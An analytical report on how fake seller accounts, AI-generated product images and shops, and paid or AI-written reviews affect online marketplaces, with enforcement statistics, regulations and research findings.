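Amazon's count of attempts by bad actors to create selling accounts fell by 88% in three years. The company said in 2022 that its vetting was deterring them from trying. The last figure appears in the 2023 edition of Amazon's *Brand Protection Report*. The next edition (2025) has no such count, and neither does the 2026 report. The 2026 report states that 100% of new sellers must complete verification, but this doesn't show how many dishonest sellers pass.

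The number of blocked attempts is the total number of attempts multiplied by the share that Amazon detects, so it can fall because there are fewer attempts or because Amazon detects a smaller share. If Amazon caught 90% of bad attempts in 2020, there were about 6.7 million attempts, and some 670,000 succeeded. At the same detection rate, the 2023 count of about 700,000 blocked attempts implies about 780,000 attempts and 78,000 successes. The 2023 count could also mean that there were still 6.7 million attempts and detection had fallen to about 10%, but Amazon is unlikely to have overlooked 6 million fraudulent new sellers.

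A more plausible explanation is that the count fell because of both deterrence and missed fraud. People with crude fakes may have given up while organised groups switched to rented identities. Outsiders could tell how much each contributed only if Amazon published how many accounts it closes soon after they open and how much money buyers lose to them. Most of the drop also came before the end of 2022, when convincing generated images and text were only beginning to spread, so it is weak evidence of whether identity checks withstand generative AI.

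Refusals can also fall because fewer honest sellers apply. Amazon.com registered 165,000 new sellers in 2025, down 44% from the year before, according to figures from the research firm Marketplace Pulse reproduced in a forum post by Seller_5ttu1AKpRj26d, *Amazon lost Seller Registrations Hit Decade Low in 2025*. That drop can't explain the fall from 2020 to 2023, but it would make any later count harder to interpret.

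TikTok Shop publishes how many seller applications it refuses and how many sellers it removes. The 2023 figures in ChannelX's *TikTok Shop blocks 2m sellers and 37m products* (2024) imply that it refused about a quarter of the applications it decided. Between the second half of 2024, reported by TikTok, and the first half of 2025, reported by Social Media Today, refusals fell by about 13% while removals rose by more than half. More bad sellers may have passed the first check, but TikTok may also have policed existing shops more strictly or had more shops to police. It attributes the removals mainly to shop-level violations, which can include counterfeit sales by a seller who gave their real name.

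Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data*, reports that TikTok's US company removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2026 and stopped nearly 65 million spam accounts at creation. These figures, TikTok's newest, cover ordinary users rather than sellers. They mostly illustrate how often people try to create fake or spam accounts when signing up requires little more than an email address or a phone number.

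### Why cheap identities hurt honest newcomers

Fake accounts also hurt honest new sellers, because buyers and marketplaces can't tell a newcomer from a cheat with a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) proved that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when new identities are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, each gets 0. Everyone can see what each name did in the past, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person. In every round, a fraction α of the players leave and new players replace them.

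When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and this threat is enough to keep everyone cooperating. The average payoff is then 1, apart from occasional mistakes. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer, which leaves the cheat better off if the others treat newcomers well. The players could all agree to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious player or one accidental offence would end all trade.

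The best workable arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. Established players sometimes cheat them, and newcomers put up with it because they will be better treated later. In a large market with few mistakes, the average payoff becomes

1 − α/(2 − α)

If 10% of players are new each round, the average loss is only 5%, but established players have to exploit newcomers in about 58% of the meetings between them to stop cheats from starting again under new identities. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better when turnover is below 30%.

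Marketplaces have gentler versions of these dues. MediaPost's *The Ins And Outs Of Brand IP Security, According To TikTok Shop* describes a probation period that limits a new seller's daily orders and product uploads. Payout holds for new sellers have a similar effect. In the model, starting newcomers on low stakes is less efficient than letting established players gain at their expense. Real marketplaces still have a good reason to start newcomers on low stakes, because a cap on orders also limits how much a fraudulent seller can take before buyers complain.

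Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for each new identity. A fee works well if everyone values money about equally. But in one of their examples, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee high enough to keep the wealthy honest drives the poor away. Similarly, on a marketplace, a $100 registration fee would hardly deter a fraudster who expects to take $2,000, but it would put off someone selling three lamps.

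Their preferred solution was a trusted intermediary that gives each person one permanent identifier per market without revealing who they are, much as some current proof-of-person schemes propose. They acknowledged that someone could collect several identifiers by using other people's identities, but expected most people to be very reluctant to allow this. Amazon's 151 registration brokers suggest that enough people will allow it for money, or without understanding what they have agreed to.

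### Laws that require seller verification

In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has required marketplaces to verify their larger sellers since June 2023. These are sellers who make at least 200 sales of new or unused consumer goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, within 12 months. Once a seller reaches that level, the marketplace has ten days to collect a bank account number, a tax number and contact details, and another ten to verify them. Sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue on a marketplace must also disclose their name and contact details to buyers.

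Under the law, verification includes checking for both falsified and misappropriated information, so it covers generated documents as well as stolen identities. But the law presumes that the information on a valid government tax document is correct, and it doesn't cover sellers below the threshold. A fake shop can sell 150 lamps at $60 each and disappear with $9,000 without reaching that threshold. To stop such a shop, marketplaces have to check sellers earlier than the law requires.

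Since February 2024, Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required marketplaces, except those run by small companies, to collect certain information before a trader makes a first sale. They must obtain the trader's contact details, an identity document or electronic identification, payment account details and any trade-register number. They must also make their best efforts to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, by checking free official databases or asking for supporting documents. The databases offer much better protection against generated content, because a model can produce supporting documents as easily as the ones first submitted.

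Early enforcement dealt mostly with disclosure and procedure. In September 2025, Temu agreed to pay $2 million in the US Federal Trade Commission's first case under the INFORM Act. The government alleged that Temu had omitted required seller information from some pages and lacked proper ways to report suspicious activity. In the EU, the European Commission began investigating AliExpress in March 2024, including how it traced traders, and in June 2025 made the company's commitments to improve that tracing legally binding. Neither case depended on whether a marketplace had accepted generated identity documents.

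## Generated listings and shops

Buyers and marketplaces mostly judge from the listing whether a seller has a lamp to sell, because even a thorough identity check can't show that. A detailed listing used to suggest that the seller had the lamp, had photographed it and knew it well enough to mention the scratch on its base. Even before Etsy tightened its *Listing Image Requirements* in October 2026, it required original photos of the actual product, with a few exceptions.

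A listing's photo never proved that the seller had the product, because a dishonest seller could copy someone else's photo. Sataua (2026), in *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy’s handmade promise*, describes a buyer who paid $4.38 on Etsy for plans to build a picnic table. The plans were for a different table, and an industry group was giving them away online. The photo belonged to a furniture company and was used without permission. Nobody knows whether AI was involved. Owners could be fake too. *Etsy sellers duping buyers with 'handmade' items*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, found a highly rated seller whose profile picture was a stock image.

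An image search can often find the source of a copied photo, but a generated photo has no source to find. A model can also write the item's description, including a flaw such as a scratch, and invent a biography for the seller, such as a couple who have made lamps for 30 years. Such a biography used to suggest that the seller had a reputation to lose.

### Missing goods, poor goods and honest illustrations

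Generated pictures appear in three quite different situations:

| Situation | What the buyer receives | Controls that don't depend on the picture |
|---|---|---|
| No product exists | Nothing | Delivery tracking, payout holds |
| A poor product looks better than it is | A cheap substitute | Returns, complaints |
| An honest seller illustrates a real product | The item as shown | None needed |

*Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes fake online stores that take card payments for goods that don't exist. Most of its examples of criminals using AI tools involve phishing, and its claim that the same tools can support fake stores is an inference.

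Sending a poor product is probably safer for a fraudster than sending nothing, because the tracking record shows a delivery and any dispute is then about quality.

Honest sellers also use AI-generated images, which complicates enforcement. A potter who uses AI to put a real bowl on a nicer table deceives nobody if the bowl looks the same. *A year in scams*, from the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), tells shoppers that an AI-generated image doesn't necessarily mean a scam. Even a perfect detector of generated images would flag the potter's listing along with fraudulent ones.

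### Invented shops on independent websites

The best-documented invented shops are independent websites. Shoppers typically reach them through social media and pay the shop directly, so no marketplace vets the seller or holds the payment.

The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses*, an October 2025 investigation, describes C'est La Vie, a shop that claimed a couple called Eileen and Patrick had run it for 29 years in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter, but whose returns address was in China. Later adverts said that Patrick had died and that Eileen was closing the shop with 80% off. Customers complained of "plastic junk". Within hours of the BBC first contacting the shop, its website listed everything as sold out. The website then briefly changed its name to "Alice and Fred", a change that would lose a real jeweller the reputation it had built over 29 years.

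The fake also hurt a real business. According to the BBC's *AI scammers stole my business name*, a Canadian jeweller who traded under the same name spent weeks answering angry customers of the Birmingham shop, some of whom sent condolences for the death of her husband.

Mabel & Daisy, which the BBC investigated at the same time, claimed to be a clothing firm run by a mother and daughter in Bristol but had an address in Hong Kong. One customer paid £40 for a dress that looked nothing like the picture, and the shop told her that returning it would cost another £20.

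In *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, Walsh reports a Which? test of similar shops. The researchers found 20 suspect websites and tried to order from six. Four sent parcels, all from China, and nothing matched its picture or description. One "knitted" cardigan was polyester with a knitting pattern printed on it. The clothes cost £200, and online marketplaces were selling apparently identical items for less than £40. Two of the six shops told Which? that they were legitimate businesses with overseas suppliers.

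That markup helps explain why these shops offer partial refunds. One customer in the same article paid £120 for two blouses, and the shop offered her 15% back, then 50%, if she kept them. If the blouses cost the seller a fifth of the price, or £24, the seller would still have £36 after refunding half, before paying for advertising.

AI makes the pictures and farewell letters cheap to produce, but the shop still has to pay for advertising, which was probably a large expense. Walsh counted more than 2,500 ads for one suspect shop, compared with 170 for a genuine boutique in the same period.

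Videos on ordinary social media accounts can avoid even that cost. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* (2026) found seven accounts whose videos had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. One account first showed a boy who supposedly made cardigans, and later a man selling inflatables with a similar sad story. TikTok removed the accounts that Which? reported, YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated, and Meta said it was investigating.

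The ASA has acted against such shops without proving that they used AI. In its ruling on Henry's Boots, it noted that pictures of a cobbler with 30 years' experience appeared to be AI-generated, but it upheld the complaint because it had received no evidence that Henry made the boots or was closing his workshop. The ASA also ruled against Marble Muse, a clothing website that posed as a British brand, without mentioning AI, because the London connection was false and the warehouse was in Asia. Neither company replied to the regulator, so an order to stop making the claims probably had little effect on whoever ran the shops.

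### Generated pictures in marketplace listings

Similar pictures have appeared on marketplaces. Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online*, a March 2025 guide from the investigative group, describes mugs apparently carved from amethyst and rose quartz that sellers offered on Amazon and Facebook pages. Buyers posted photos of mugs that looked little like the pictures. A cat-shaped stained-glass lamp sold for under $23 on Walmart, Amazon and eBay, while simpler stained-glass lamps cost at least $100. Some buyers of the cat lamp received painted plastic.

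Some sellers protected themselves with the wording of their listings. Sellers of mugs used phrases such as "crystal-like", and an eBay seller of lifelike animal ornaments described them as two-dimensional in the listing's title. This wording may make it harder for buyers to get a refund, even though they bought the item because of its picture.

AI-generated product photos have led to complaints and refund disputes in China, according to *AI-Generated Product Images Mislead Chinese Online Shoppers*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry's summary is AI-generated and contains no figures, so it gives little indication of how common the problem is.

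The evidence that a model made the pictures varies from case to case:

| Case | Where buyers found or bought it | Evidence of generated content |
|---|---|---|
| C'est La Vie | Independent website | Expert opinion |
| Mabel & Daisy | Independent website | Journalists' and researchers' judgement |
| "Artisan" videos | Social media, with links to independent websites | Researchers' judgement |
| Henry's Boots | Independent website | The regulator's impression |
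| Marble Muse | Independent website | None in the ruling |
| Crystal mugs | Marketplace listings and Facebook pages | Visible flaws in the pictures |
| Highland cow crochet pattern | Etsy listing | The seller's own admission |
| Product photos in China | Online merchants | Database entry |

A listing for a crochet pattern showed cows with different horns, hooves and scarves, although all supposedly came from the same one. Bellingcat recommended looking for such inconsistencies, but this clue is less reliable now that image models can edit an existing picture.

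### How much of the rise in fashion complaints AI explains

Citizens Advice (2026), a charity covering England and Wales, received 17,744 complaints about clothing and footwear in 2025, up 21% from 14,620 in 2024. Fisher (2026), in *Fashion Complaints Hit 18,000 as AI Supercharges Retail Scams*, writes that fashion retailers' growing use of AI contributed to the total. One of the charity's experts says that AI makes it easier to trick shoppers with false pictures. The charity didn't count complaints that involved AI, so its figures don't show how much AI contributed.

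The largest category was faulty goods, at 18%, followed by late or missing deliveries, at 13%. About 1,370 complaints, or one in 13, involved a scam. Even if there had been no scams in 2024 and AI had been behind every one in 2025, scams would explain less than half of the 3,124 extra complaints. Some complaints about misleading pictures may have been recorded in other categories, such as breach of contract, so AI's share could be higher, but it is still unlikely to explain most of the increase.

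The figures are even less informative about marketplaces, because only 874 of the complaints, about 5%, fell under online marketplaces or internet auctions. Most concerned retailers' own websites and apps.

Other totals also don't count AI-generated listings and shops separately. Which? cites record UK losses of £118.1 million to purchase scams in 2025, but that figure covers every kind of false sale. The ASA sent platforms 169 scam alerts that year, ten of them about deepfake videos, all for cryptocurrency scams. The regulator says many more of the scam ads and websites it saw appeared to use AI, but gives no number.

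### What volume does to search, review queues and image matching

Few listings can appear near the top of a marketplace's search results. If one in 500 gets there, an illustrator who posts 50 listings has roughly a one in ten chance of getting any to the top, while a shop that posts 5,000 generated ones can expect to get ten there. The shop can also watch which pictures sell and make more like them. Etsy's *Seller Policy* (2026) states that more completed orders and good reviews often raise a shop's visibility, so early sales can bring more sales.

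Human artists report losing out in this way. Sataua mentions one whose pet portraits ranked below AI-made ones selling for a fraction of her price. Shopifreaks' *Etsy sellers flee over AI-generated listings and unenforced disclosure rules* (2026), which summarises reporting by *WIRED*, describes a Colorado artist who made $40,000 from watercolour pet portraits in 2021. Her sales fell by 30% in 2022 and by another 50% the following year as cheaper AI portraits began to outrank hers. Image generators only became widely available during 2022, so something else probably contributed to the first drop. Many of these AI portraits push human work down the page without being fraudulent, since Etsy allows AI art if the seller discloses it.

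Volume also overwhelms human review. Etsy had 5.8 million active sellers in the third quarter of 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Etsy's CEO rewrote its AI rules after sellers walked out*). If each seller posted one new listing a month and a person spent 30 seconds reviewing it, Etsy would need about 300 full-time reviewers. With ten listings each, it would need 3,000. Etsy combines automated systems with manual monitoring and user reports, so a person probably never sees most listings unless something flags them.

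Duplicate-image checks work only when sellers reuse pictures, as some still do. Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping* found the photo of "Mabel & Daisy" on five other shops' websites, with different names for the two women. Generating a separate photo for each of the six shops would have cost about 15 cents in total at OpenAI's prices. The people behind these shops probably didn't do so because nobody was comparing the pictures before the shops opened.

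Newly generated pictures would also hide a product's history. Bellingcat notes that some sellers remove a listing after it gets bad reviews, then post the item again. An image search can turn up the old listing and its reviews, but not if the new listing has a new picture.

### Upload caps, disclosure rules and bans

In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, limited users to three new titles a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*. Amazon said it hadn't seen a spike in publishing and was lowering an existing limit to prevent abuse. The Alliance of Independent Authors learned that the limit also covers journals and other books with little text, and that users can request an exemption. ScribeCount's *KDP AI Content Policy*, an undated guide for authors, says the limit is still three a day.

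A cap of three books a day still allows 1,095 a year per account. It mainly forces someone who wants to publish more to open more accounts, such as 34 accounts for 100 books a day. TikTok Shop's limit on new sellers' daily uploads has the same effect. But a cap can't stop a single bad listing. Bellingcat found a diet cookbook for people with kidney disease credited to an "experienced author" who appeared nowhere online except on Amazon's pages, and whose portrait closely resembled an AI-generated stock image.

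Amazon requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations. Etsy requires sellers to disclose AI use in the listing, where buyers can see it. These rules depend on sellers' honesty, and a seller who falsely claims to run a family workshop is unlikely to disclose AI use. Sellers told *WIRED* that Etsy doesn't enforce its rule, and an Etsy executive replied that enforcement is complex.

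The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA upheld complaints about a toy dog advert that showed what appeared to be real or AI-generated puppies. Another firm, Wiggin, concludes that an AI label can't correct a misleading overall impression.

On 22 October 2026, Etsy went further. Many active buyers had said they couldn't tell which items involved AI, and this had become one of the top three barriers to shopping there more often, according to Morton (2026), in *Etsy Bans AI-Generated Patterns, Tightens Listing Photo Rules*. The new rules have four main parts:

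- Most listings need at least one unedited photo of the actual item against a real background. Additional pictures may use AI if they show the item accurately.
- Sellers may not post bot-generated listings without human involvement. AI creations need individual prompting and creative input for each item.
- AI may not write patterns, recipes or other practical instructions, and listings for these must show a real result.
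- Sellers must still disclose when they use AI to create an item.

Etsy chose not to ban AI altogether, arguing that a blanket ban would treat helpful and misleading uses the same (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). It is stricter about instructions and bans AI-written ones, because a buyer may spend hours crocheting before discovering that a pattern doesn't work.

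The photo rule is meant to make listing photos evidence of a real product again. It should help against sellers who post only obvious renderings, since Etsy can remove those listings without waiting for a buyer to complain. But a fraudster can generate a plain, slightly crooked picture of a lamp on a kitchen table and upload it as the unedited photo. And an honest seller who crops or straightens the only photo of a real lamp breaks the rule. Andrei Hagiu, a business professor at Boston University, told Sataua that working out how someone made a product or image is costly and that "enforcement will inevitably be imperfect".

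## Generated reviews

People can review a product they have never seen, so marketplaces also look for evidence outside the text. Before a review appears, Amazon checks details such as the account's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history. If a review looks suspicious but the evidence is incomplete, Amazon says its investigators look for further signals.

Judging by how each defence works, only the comparison of texts depended heavily on human writing:

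| Defence | What it catches | Did it depend on human writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase link | Reviewers who never bought the item | No. Somebody has to place and pay for an order |
| Account history | New accounts, and groups of accounts that review the same products | Mostly not, though a believable history used to take many written reviews |
| Timing | Sudden bursts of reviews for one product | No. A burst is visible whoever wrote the reviews |
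| Text similarity | Copied or lightly reworded reviews | Yes. Writing each fake from scratch cost too much |

AI can now vary the wording of fake reviews at little cost, so comparing reviews for similar text catches mainly careless fraudsters. Checks on purchases, links between accounts and timing still work unless the fraudster also pays for orders, maintains separate accounts and spreads the reviews out over time.

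### Paid Amazon reviews before generative AI

Sellers were buying convincing reviews in bulk well before language models could write them. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups between October 2019 and June 2020. A recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price through PayPal. Some sellers added $5 to $10. Because the purchase was real, the review carried Amazon's "verified purchase" label.

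If an item costs the seller m to make and sells for p, the formula in the paper puts the cost of one fake review at roughly

m + 0.25p

The second term covers Amazon's 15% fee, sales tax and PayPal's charge. For a $60 lamp that costs $20 to make, a review costs the seller about $35. Using a model to write the text for a fraction of a cent saves very little, perhaps part of the extra $5 to $10. Generative AI makes a much bigger difference to unverified reviews, which need only an account and some text.

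The paid reviews seem to have increased sales, at least for a while. The products' weekly sales rose from about 16 units to about 20 after recruiting began, although some of the extra sales were the reviewers' own purchases. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but after a median delay of 53 days, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. After sellers stopped recruiting, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests that many real buyers were disappointed.

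To estimate the effect on honest sellers, Gandhi and colleagues modelled how shoppers respond to ratings and then simulated the same marketplace without fake reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, a summary of the 2025 version, fake reviews raise the unit sales of sellers who buy them by an average of 27.2% and lower those of honest sellers by 4.4%. In the 2024 draft, the effects were slightly smaller, at 25.4% and 4.1%. In that draft's sample, the dishonest sellers gained about 168,000 sales and the honest ones lost about 185,000. The percentages differ so much because the honest sellers' loss was spread over far more products.

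The products with paid reviews were also worse on average. The 2024 draft estimates that 64% of genuine reviewers would give five stars to a product without paid reviews, compared with 41% for a product with them.

Honest sellers also suffer when shoppers distrust all ratings. If news about AI-written reviews makes buyers doubt every five-star rating, a good new lamp could lose sales even if nobody has posted a fake review of any lamp. The effect on Amazon itself is less clear. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li reported in a 2024 draft that fake reviews slightly increase its revenue, but concluded in the revised version (2025) that they ultimately harm the platform.

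### Trustpilot reviews after new models and price cuts

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for signs of generated text in real reviews without trying to identify individual fakes. They reasoned that if people use AI to write reviews, the reviews should change when AI suddenly gets cheaper or better. They collected 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, covering about 137,000 companies. Trustpilot is a review site rather than a marketplace, since it doesn't handle sales.

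The researchers listed ten dates on which OpenAI had cut its prices or released a model. On four dates it only cut prices, on four it only released new models, and on two it did both. They compared reviews from the seven days before each date with reviews from the seven days after it, leaving out the day itself. These windows contained about 2.8 million reviews of 72,000 companies.

Ratings can change in any given week for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a postal strike. The researchers therefore compared unverified reviews with verified ones, which are harder to fake and should respond less to a new model. Their main equation was

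Y = company effect + week effect + β₁·Unverified + β₂·After + β₃·(Unverified × After) + error

Y is an outcome such as a company's average rating on a given day. β₁ is the usual gap between unverified and verified reviews, and β₂ is the change in verified reviews after the event. β₃, the result of interest, is the change in unverified reviews beyond the change in verified ones. If unverified ratings fell by 0.03 stars and verified ratings by 0.01, β₃ would be −0.02.

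| Outcome | Change in verified reviews | Additional change in unverified reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | No significant change | −0.017 stars |
| One-star share | No significant change | +0.34 percentage points |
| Five-star share | No significant change | −0.46 percentage points |

All three changes in the last column are statistically significant. Before the events, the two kinds of review moved in parallel, as the method requires. Afterwards, the gap in ratings was widest around days three to five and then narrowed.

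The effects are small. Unverified ratings were already about one star lower than verified ones, so a further drop of 0.017 stars makes little difference for a typical company. If the 0.34 points applied evenly to every unverified review, they would have added about 1,900 one-star reviews over the ten weeks. This figure is rough because the equation weights each company's day equally, regardless of how many reviews the company received that day.

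New models drove the result. The four dates with only a new model showed clear effects on all three outcomes, while the price cuts together showed none. This makes sense because text was already so cheap. At the March 2023 price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 50-word review cost about a hundredth of a cent, so a further cut would save too little to change a fraudster's plans. Examined separately, the March 2023 price cut did show effects on average ratings and five-star reviews. But OpenAI also first let outside developers build on the model behind ChatGPT at that time, so it was arguably a new-model date too.

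The two dates that combined a price cut with a new model showed no effect. Lerman and colleagues point out that one of the models couldn't write text at all and the other, GPT-4 Turbo, was relatively expensive. They acknowledge that two events are too few for a conclusion. Late Christmas deliveries could have provoked complaints around one of the four new-model dates, 18 December 2024. That probably doesn't explain the result, since significant effects also appeared around the other three releases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini.

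### No clear change in volume or similarity

The researchers found no reliable change in the number of reviews, their length or how similar they were. To measure similarity, they converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists for each company, and calculated how close each review was to its company's average. They had expected AI to make the reviews more alike. Perhaps too few reviews were AI-written for a difference to show, or perhaps the AI-written ones were as varied as the rest.

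There was some evidence that a company was more likely to receive a burst of 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a single day after new models came out, especially around the third day. But the increase wasn't statistically significant when averaged over the whole week and all ten events. Such bursts are also rare, appearing in about one in 860 of the daily records in the sample, so a few unusual companies could affect the estimate.

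### Whether companies are attacking their rivals

Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies used the new models to attack competitors. They argue that a fake five-star review points to the company that benefits, while a fake one-star review could have come from anyone. They also cite earlier evidence that negative reviews influence buyers more than positive ones do.

Fake reviews attacking rivals would be a change from Amazon, where paid reviews were almost all positive. Gandhi and colleagues calculated that attacking a rival there was far less profitable than praising one's own product. For a lamp, an attacker had to pay the rival's full price, about $64 with tax, while a positive review of the seller's own lamp cost $35. Some of the customers driven away from the rival would also go to a third seller. An unverified Trustpilot review requires no purchase, but some of the rival's customers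 would still go to other sellers instead of the attacker.

But the data don't identify who wrote the reviews or why, so the attack on rivals is an inference. Other explanations also fit a small shift towards one-star reviews:

- **Honest complaints.** GPT-4o was available free in ChatGPT, so an angry customer could also use it to write a complaint.
- **Extortion.** Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, describes scammers who post fake one-star reviews and demand money to remove them. They need not be competitors.
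- **Better filtering.** The data include only reviews that Trustpilot left online. If it became better at removing fake praise, the remaining reviews would look more negative.

Lerman and colleagues consider the filtering explanation less likely, because platforms probably respond more slowly than fraudsters and a general change in filtering should have affected companies more evenly. Among companies with at least 50 reviews, the effects were concentrated in the quarter with the fewest reviews and the quarter with the most. Lerman and colleagues suggest that a few bad reviews can damage a small company's reputation, while taking even a small share of a large company's customers is worthwhile. But a filter can also treat small and large companies differently.

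The share of one-star reviews can also rise because there are fewer five-star reviews. In the paper's regressions on review counts, the number of unverified one-star reviews fell slightly relative to verified ones, whereas a wave of attacks should have raised it. Those regressions failed the parallel-trends check, so they don't rule out attacks. In one passage, the one-star share initially falls after a new model's release, which contradicts the main estimates.

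The study presents its estimates as a lower bound on AI activity because they miss deleted reviews and people who were already using AI. That is reasonable if generated reviews caused the change in unverified reviews after new models came out. The study provides fairly good evidence that this change occurred, but much weaker evidence about who was responsible.

### How many reviews are AI-written

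The most direct estimates come from companies that sell detection tools. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, reports that Pangram ran its AI-text detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers and flagged 909, or about 3%. The Transparency Company, which sells software for detecting fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and said in December 2024 that 2.3 million, also about 3%, were partly or wholly AI-written.

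The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the reviews and methods were so different. False alarms also matter a lot at rates this low. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, about 300 of Pangram's 909 flags would be mistakes.

Not all AI-written reviews are fake. Pangram found that 93% of the reviews it flagged as AI-written were verified purchases. Spero takes this as a sign that the "verified purchase" label is no longer reliable, but some of these reviews may come from genuine customers who used ChatGPT to tidy up their notes. Paid reviewers also buy the product, so readers can't use the label to tell them apart from genuine customers.

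The flagged reviews were more positive than the others. About 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of human reviews. The shift on Trustpilot was in the opposite direction, but both results can be true, since these figures describe reviews on the front pages of best-selling products and the Trustpilot result is a week-by-week change in unverified reviews of businesses.

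Estimates of fake reviews in general are higher. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, or 7.4% of the reviews posted that year, according to 9Colonne. For products whose sellers were known to buy reviews, Gandhi and colleagues estimated that an average of 47% of reviews were fake, but that rate does not apply to Amazon as a whole.

### Whether readers and software can tell

Shoppers were bad at spotting fake reviews even when people wrote them. Participants in the survey by Gandhi and colleagues had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews were but were poor at identifying which products had them. Reading the reviews didn't help, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The number of reviews was a better clue, but participants paid little attention to it. Hollenbeck explains in Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong financial reason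 to make their reviews seem authentic.

AI-written reviews are hard to spot. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng and colleagues (2025) asked people to separate real product reviews from generated ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and the language models tested did no better. Participants were sceptical of positive reviews and especially likely to believe fake negative ones, which would make generated attacks on a rival more effective than generated praise.

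Detectors trained to spot generated reviews can do much better on familiar text. *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* (Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach, 2026) reports that one detector scored 99.98% on the kinds of reviews it had been trained on but did worse on a separate benchmark.

### AI summaries give fake reviews more weight

Many shoppers no longer need to read individual reviews. In August 2023 Amazon began to show an AI-written summary above them, and Walmart, Best Buy and Yelp also use summaries. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that the way Amazon builds its summary favours fakes:

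1. Software finds the topics that reviews mention most often, such as "easy to assemble".
2. Other software judges whether each review that mentions one of these topics is positive or negative about it.
3. A small language model turns the results into a paragraph.

A review that mentions none of the common topics does not affect the result. Real customers often write about unusual experiences, such as a lampshade that frightens the cat. Someone paid to praise a lamp they don't care about tends to mention the same general merits as everyone else.

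The researchers tested this on an archive of paid reviews. When they grouped each product's reviews by topic, 50% of the fakes fell into a common group, compared with 42% of authentic reviews. If half of a product's reviews were fake, fakes would make up about 55% of the reviews used in the summary.

The researchers also examined nearly 17,000 products on Amazon in September 2025. They couldn't know which products had fake reviews, so they used grades from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of reviews, and treated products sold by Amazon itself as unlikely to have fakes. Among products with similar star ratings on the same page of search results, summaries for the suspicious ones were about 0.1 stars more positive. Products sold by Amazon had less positive summaries than those sold by others, but this difference disappeared among products that cost more than $100. That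 fits the theory, because a paid review of an expensive product costs the seller more.

After Amazon introduced the summaries, the suspicious products' sales ranks improved by around 20% relative to other products. The evidence that the summaries caused this change is weaker because RateBud's grades date from 2025 and may partly reflect what happened to the products after the summaries were introduced.

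The archived fakes came from the paid-review market and predate generative AI. Generated reviews could make the problem worse, since a model given only a product description will probably praise the obvious features. But a fraudster can ask the model for unusual details, which would help the reviews get past a similarity check but give them less influence on the summary.

### How many reviews platforms remove

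Review platforms report very large numbers of blocked and deleted reviews:

| Platform | Year | Reviews blocked or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2022 | Over 200 million |
| Amazon | 2023 | Over 250 million |
| Amazon | 2024 | Over 275 million |
| Amazon | 2025 | "Hundreds of millions" |
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 292 million |
| Trustpilot | 2024 | 4.5 million |
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 7.8 million |
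| Tripadvisor | 2024 | About 2.7 million |

Amazon's totals cover suspected fakes that it stopped before publication. The 2023 figure is from Amazon (2024), and Amazon gave no exact number for 2025. Google's total includes every kind of review that broke its policies, not only fakes. Google published more than 1 billion reviews in the same year, so it stopped roughly one in five. Yelp is hard to compare because its software moves many reviews to a separate "not recommended" page, where they stay visible but don't count towards the star rating.

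Trustpilot's total of removed reviews rose by 73% in a year, based on the 2025 figure in BriefGlance's *Trustpilot Expands AI-Driven Review Tools to Boost Brand Visibility*. Generated reviews and better detection could both have contributed. Trustpilot's detection tools include generative AI, and automatic removals had already risen by 53% in 2024, according to TechInformed. The totals in the table don't separate AI-written reviews from other removed reviews.

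They also do not show how many fakes get through. The consumer group Which? set up a fake business on Google and bought reviews for it from a broker. Google published the reviews, even though it had said it scans every review before publication.

### Laws against fake reviews

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews since October 2024. It covers reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. It also bars businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The penalty can reach almost $52,000 per violation. A marketplace that only hosts someone else's fake review generally doesn't break the rule.

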